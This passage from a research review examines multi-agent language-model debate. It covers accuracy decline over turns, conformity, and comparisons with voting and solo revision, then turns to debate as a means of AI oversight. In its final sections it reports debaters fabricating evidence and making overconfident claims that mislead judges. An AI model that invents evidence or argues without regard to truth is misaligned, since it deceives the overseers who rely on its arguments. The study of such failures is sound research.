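Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) changed the debaters themselves in *The Value of Variance*. They first looked for warning signs in debates among five agents, such as how often an agent changes its answer, how often the agents disagree, and how easily the final vote would change if one agent dropped out. On school mathematics problems, a combined score for the uncertainty of the group's output averaged 0.67 when the debate ended with a wrong answer and 0.09 when it ended with a right one.

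Tang and colleagues then trained the agents by rewarding them for answering correctly, keeping a steady position, agreeing with each other and reaching a clear result. They gave agents with a history of instability stronger rewards for steadiness. They report that the trained groups recovered from failing debates with more than 25% higher accuracy than groups trained by earlier methods.

The warning signs take less computation than DRIFTJudge, since software can count changes of answer without running another model. But Tang and colleagues tested them on a different problem from drift. They compared debates that ended wrong with debates that ended right, whether or not the models ever had the right answer. Hard questions produce both more disagreement and more wrong answers, so a large gap in scores between the two sets of debates doesn't show that the score can detect when a debate loses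 a good answer.

A group can also drift while its agents agree, as in the debate about fights at Chinese schools, where all three agents trusted a nonexistent report. Rewarding agreement could make such cases more common. The reward for right answers is meant to counter this, but it works only on training questions that have a reference answer.

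## What the finding means for debate as reasoning and as oversight

Becker and colleagues studied one debate system, with expert roles, a short memory and a standing request to improve the answer. Researchers have also varied the number of turns in other systems, and most found that extra turns either don't help or lower accuracy by a few points.

### Longer debates in other systems

The clearest figures come from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025). Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven datasets, then revised their answers after reading one another's. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

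| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Five agents vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Vote after 2 turns of debate | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Vote after 3 turns | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Vote after 5 turns | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Accuracy is highest with no debate and falls as the debate goes on. For Qwen, nearly all of the decline between two and five turns comes from arithmetic, school mathematics and formal logic, while accuracy on the other four datasets hardly changes.

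The evidence from Becker's group is weaker. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) had three agents discuss StrategyQA questions for one to ten turns before they could vote. A line fitted to the results slopes slightly downward, but accuracy jumps at the tenth turn, and with three runs per setting the slope may mean little. Still, the results don't show the steady benefit that Becker found on the same dataset in a 2024 study, which let debates end when the agents agreed.

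In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had agents read articles of the Japanese Civil Code and debate whether a statement follows from them. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy also fell as debates grew from one turn to five, while adding agents raised it slightly.

One of their examples closely resembles the *Jane Eyre* debate. Three agents judged the statement that a creditor who holds real estate as security pays its management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. All three rightly accepted it in turn one. In turn two, one agent objected that the article in front of them mentions no such exception, the other two agreed, and the group switched to the wrong answer.

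The resemblance is unsurprising, because the system also has three generated expert roles, a two-turn memory and an instruction to criticise earlier answers. Debate can still be useful for this task despite the decline. Qwen3-8B's debates with voting got 89.4% right on average, compared with 83.0% for a vote among three separate answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, debate scored lower, at 68.5% against 73.1%.

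Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, plotted accuracy by turn on two sets of mathematics problems, one of which includes images. Accuracy levelled off or fluctuated, declining slightly on the text-only set. They conclude that adding agents works better than adding turns, but their evidence is weak. On the text-only problems, two and four agents each got 53.4% right, and six got 56.6%. With 500 questions, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

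### A task where debate helps

The best case for debate comes from a task where the agents can check their work against something outside the conversation. In *From Soliloquy to Agora*, Lin, Ling and colleagues (2026) had two teams, each built on a different model, translate planning problems from words into equations and code. A solver, a program that computes the best solution, runs each team's code. The teams then debate until their numerical results match or they run out of turns.

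On three hard datasets, debate reached 81.1%, 74.0% and 70.0%, while the better of the two teams alone reached 79.3%, 71.0% and 63.0%. On the last of these, debate also solved about a quarter of the problems that both teams had first got wrong. No vote or judge could have done that by choosing between the two answers. (The figure is approximate. The counts behind it imply that one team started with 42% of the problems right, but its reported accuracy was 32%.)

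Lin and colleagues also report that most of the gain comes in the first turn, with a jump from 54.1% to 79.3% on one dataset. But 54.1% is GPT-4o's score by itself, without the team's tools and stored examples, and 79.3% is the GPT-4o team's score before any debate, so the jump may have nothing to do with debate. Even in this system, accuracy on an easier dataset fell from 93.4% to 92.5% between turns two and three.

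A solver exposes code that fails and results that differ, which gives the teams something definite to argue about, whereas the *Jane Eyre* agents had only each other's opinions. The solver still can't confirm that the equations describe the problem correctly.

### Giving up a right answer to agree

Many researchers blame conformity for the losses. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten different groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The agents answered separately, then revised their answers over two turns.

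Debate lowered accuracy compared with a vote on the models' separate answers in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on MMLU and in four on school mathematics. The largest drop was in a group of one Llama and two weaker Mistrals, whose accuracy on MMLU fell from 40% to 28%. The accuracy of three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, changed by less than a percentage point on every task.

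When agents changed their answers, they moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the others shared it. Wynn and colleagues interpret this as social pressure.

Following the majority can be sensible. If most agents are usually right, an agent that disagrees with the rest is probably wrong, and switching will correct more mistakes than it causes. The rule fails when most of the group is weak, as with the two Mistrals. A lone agent that is right should prevail through the quality of its argument, but these agents apparently can't judge arguments well enough. Wynn and colleagues also instructed the agents to maximise a payoff that depended only on being right, and this did not significantly reduce the harmful switches.

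Agents can adopt an answer without adopting the reasons for it. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) had three agents answer medical questions separately and then debate for one turn. Among agents that shared an answer, the explanations became less alike after the debate, though the change was clear on only one of the two datasets. This is one more reason to treat agreement after a debate as weak evidence that an answer is right.

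Conformity is probably not the main reason debates end with wrong answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues sorted 100 failed debates by hand. In 65, the agents had reinforced each other's mistakes, and in 17 a right answer came up but was not selected as the final answer. That leaves at most 18 in which a right agent gave in to a wrong majority. The share could be higher among debates that drift, since those debates must have had a good answer at some point.

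### Why debate might make no difference on average

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why debate adds so little to a vote. In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight, and its chance of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each turn, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent it saw choose that answer.

Suppose that a question has two options, and an agent puts a weight of 3 on the right one and 2 on the wrong one. Its chance of being right is 3/5, or 0.6. It now reads the answer of one peer with the same weights. If the peer is right, which has a probability of 0.6, the agent's weights become 4 and 2. If the peer is wrong, they become 3 and 3. The agent's expected chance of being right is now

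0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

which is where it started. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale: its expected value after the next step is always its present value. Individual debates still wander towards the right answer or away from it, but on average the agents get neither better nor worse.

Voting does help in this model. If five agents each have a 60% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. With more agents, the figure approaches 100%, as long as each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other answer.

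The theorem depends heavily on simplifying assumptions. Agents count answers and ignore arguments, every peer has equal influence, and all the agents start with the same beliefs. Debate would raise accuracy if right answers tended to come with more convincing arguments, and lower it if clever-sounding objections tended to beat plain right answers. The theorem therefore shows only that debate can't help when agents just count answers. When Choi and colleagues changed the protocol so that right answers had more influence, debate improved.

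Their own results also include a case that the model doesn't explain. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent got 81% right and a vote without debate got 99%, but the group got only 67% after five turns of debate. The model can account for some of the loss, because agents that copy each other no longer make independent mistakes, so voting corrects fewer of them. But random changes alone don't explain why the group ended up well below a single agent. They also don't explain the smaller decline in the multiple-choice debates of Becker and colleagues, where more answers got worse than got better.

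### Debating compared with revising alone

The added effect could come from the other agents or simply from the request to think again. Becker and colleagues can't tell which, because none of their agents revised alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) includes that control. Teams of ten copies of a small model answered a question, revised twice, and then voted. In the debate condition, each agent saw the answers and reasoning of the other nine. In another condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third, it saw solutions to unrelated problems, to test whether a longer prompt alone causes trouble.

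| Task | Model | One agent, no revision | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM-Hard) | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Hard) | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
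| | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

In all six comparisons, agents that revised their answers alone were more accurate than agents that debated, and debate used two to three times as many tokens. The differences for Llama are small enough to be due to chance, but both differences for Ministral and the difference for Qwen on exam questions are statistically significant. Accuracy also tended to rise from turn to turn when agents revised alone. So, at least for these models, repeated requests to reconsider do not in themselves reduce accuracy.

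Debate still beat a single unrevised answer in four of the six rows. Most of the gain seems to come from revising and voting, but a reader who compared only those two columns would attribute all of it to debate.

The other agents did harm in more than one way. Qwen agents' answers to the mathematics problems became more uniform, which looks like conformity. On average, 84% of Qwen agents gave the most popular answer after debate, compared with 73% after revising alone. Ministral agents' answers to the same problems became less uniform, and agents with a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time. Seeing unrelated solutions alone cut Ministral's accuracy from 48.3% to 31.3%, and seeing real peer answers cut it further, to 20.7%. More than half of the damage could therefore come from reading a lot of extra text.

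These results support the idea that interaction itself can cause drift, but they don't show whether it did in the debates of Becker and colleagues. Those agents were copies of a much larger model, with expert roles, a fixed speaking order and a standing request to improve the answer. To find out, someone would have to run that system with a single agent revising its own answer for seven turns.

Newer models may also be less easily swayed. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) tested several, including three versions of GPT-5.6, on 50 political and social questions. Agents told to be friendly reported strong agreement in at least 71% of replies, while those told to be hostile did so in at most 19%. Yet in over 90% of comparisons, an agent's final choice was the same as its first.

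Opinion questions have no right answer, so this result doesn't show that the same agents would keep a correct answer to a factual question. It does suggest that an agent's stated disagreement is a poor guide to whether it will change its answer. Newer models can still decline in long debates, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in the stopping experiments.

### From joint answers to a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to supervise AI. Two AI systems argue before a human judge, who may be unable to answer the question or check an answer unaided. The debaters take opposing sides and try to persuade the judge, and they never have to produce a joint answer. The hope is that each will expose the other's false claims, so that honesty becomes the winning strategy. According to Lin and colleagues, the debaters in the original demonstration argued without language,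 by revealing single pixels of an image to a simple classifier that acted as judge.

Becker and colleagues did not test oversight debate, so any link between it and drift is an inference. Some of their error types depend on agents trying to agree. If agents don't share a draft, they can't keep polishing it until it fails the test. A third option like the "Option B-variant" can't win if the judge must choose between two fixed answers. Excessive agreement should also be rarer, because a debater that gives in loses.

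Other errors could carry over to debates before a judge. Repetition and side issues might make the decisive point hard to find in a long transcript, especially for a judge with limited time or ability. The last speaker might also have an advantage. The effect of invented facts is harder to predict. In the debate about fights at Chinese schools, a second agent vouched for the nonexistent report, whereas an opponent would have had a reason to attack it. But a debater assigned the wrong side also has more reason to invent evidence, and a judge who can't look it up may not know whom to believe.

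### Experiments with opposing sides

Invented evidence did become a problem in the experiments reported in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025). Two models debated whether an answer written by GPT-4 contained a mistake. The paper compared debaters on opposing sides, debaters who seek consensus, and its own cooperative version, in which each debater supplies evidence the other has missed and software checks both debaters' quotations.

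The table gives F2 scores, which combine the share of mistakes the judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, giving more weight to the first. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

| Debaters | Better model alone | Opposing sides | Consensus | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
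| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Debate with opposing sides did worse than the better single model in every pair, by 2 to 57 points. The judge missed many more mistakes. A score that weighs missed mistakes and false alarms equally also fell in every pair, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the result. The typical faults in these transcripts were fabricated evidence and overconfident claims, while debaters in consensus debates tended to repeat each other.

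The judge seems to matter a lot. In the first two rows, the same debaters score 56.4 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 80.2 with Llama. The gap was smaller when averaged over ten runs, at 62 against 71.

Chen and colleagues explain the failure with a result from game theory. Since each debater gains only by winning, there is an equilibrium in which their arguments have no connection to the truth, and a perfectly rational judge would learn nothing from them. This is the worst case and doesn't predict what debaters will usually do. A rational judge could also ignore the debate and do no worse than before, so the theory can't account for scores far below a single model's, which must come from judges that believed bad arguments.

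This does not show that debate fails as oversight, because the judge was the same model as one of the debaters, whereas the proposal is for a judge who is less capable than both. Chen and colleagues also cite Khan and colleagues (2024), who found that debaters tend to be more persuasive when they argue for the correct answer. Qian cites Kenton and colleagues (2024), who tested weaker models as judges. Debate helped those judges when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, but results on other tasks were mixed.

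Only some of this evidence concerns debate length. Chen and colleagues found that debates with opposing sides got worse with more turns, while the cooperative version held steady. They also varied the limit on model calls in a test on school mathematics. Raising it from four to eight cut the accuracy of opposing-sides debate from 88.4% to 47.4%, and at 16 calls accuracy was 56.4%. The extra calls probably went into longer debates, but the cooperative version stayed at about 90% at every limit, so length alone can't be the cause.

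According to Qian, Kenton and colleagues found no significant benefit from extra turns, but that does not mean the extra turns did harm. FOCUS could help to distinguish harm from a lack of benefit if researchers asked the judge for a verdict after every turn and scored it against the reference answer. They would also need to compare these verdicts with those of a judge who reconsiders the question without hearing further argument.
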